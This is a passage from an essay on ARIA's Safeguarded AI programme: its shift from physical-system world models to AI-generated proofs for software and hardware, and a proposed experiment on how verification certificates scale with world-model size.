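The plan has since changed twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI because he expected general models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Eight projects with £22 million are now testing whether AI can produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.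 The first-round projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their planned end.

ARIA attributes these changes to rapid AI progress, so they are not evidence that verifying world models failed. But they postpone the most informative demonstration of that approach. Software and hardware already have exact descriptions, whereas someone has to build and justify a model of a supply chain.

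The programme's position is close to the view that the model is the hard input. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that physical systems with neural controllers have state spaces too large for techniques designed for handwritten programs. The programme is betting that AI can find neural certificates for these systems. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

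### An experiment on growing world models

Researchers could test that bet by measuring how certificates grow with model size. They could build world models of one physical system, such as a warehouse or a small electricity grid, with 200, 2,000 and 20,000 variables, using handwritten rules for some and neural transition functions for others. Before running any tool, they would fix the specification and all the assumptions about people. For each model, they would then record the time to find a certificate, its length and the time to check it. They should also publish the failed runs, because data on certificates alone would leave out the cases where the tools found none.

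If certificates grew roughly in proportion to the model's description, the number of states would matter little for such systems, and AI that finds proofs well could make large world models practical to verify. If certificate length doubled with every few variables, better proof search would help only until the models grew somewhat larger. Comparing handwritten with neural transition functions would show whether learning preserves the regularity that short proofs need. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a middle course in which an agent learns both a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse, and measures the error between them.

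The researchers would also have to run the real system and count how often it did something that the model excludes. Otherwise, a model could score well by leaving out whatever makes verification hard, such as the people in the warehouse.
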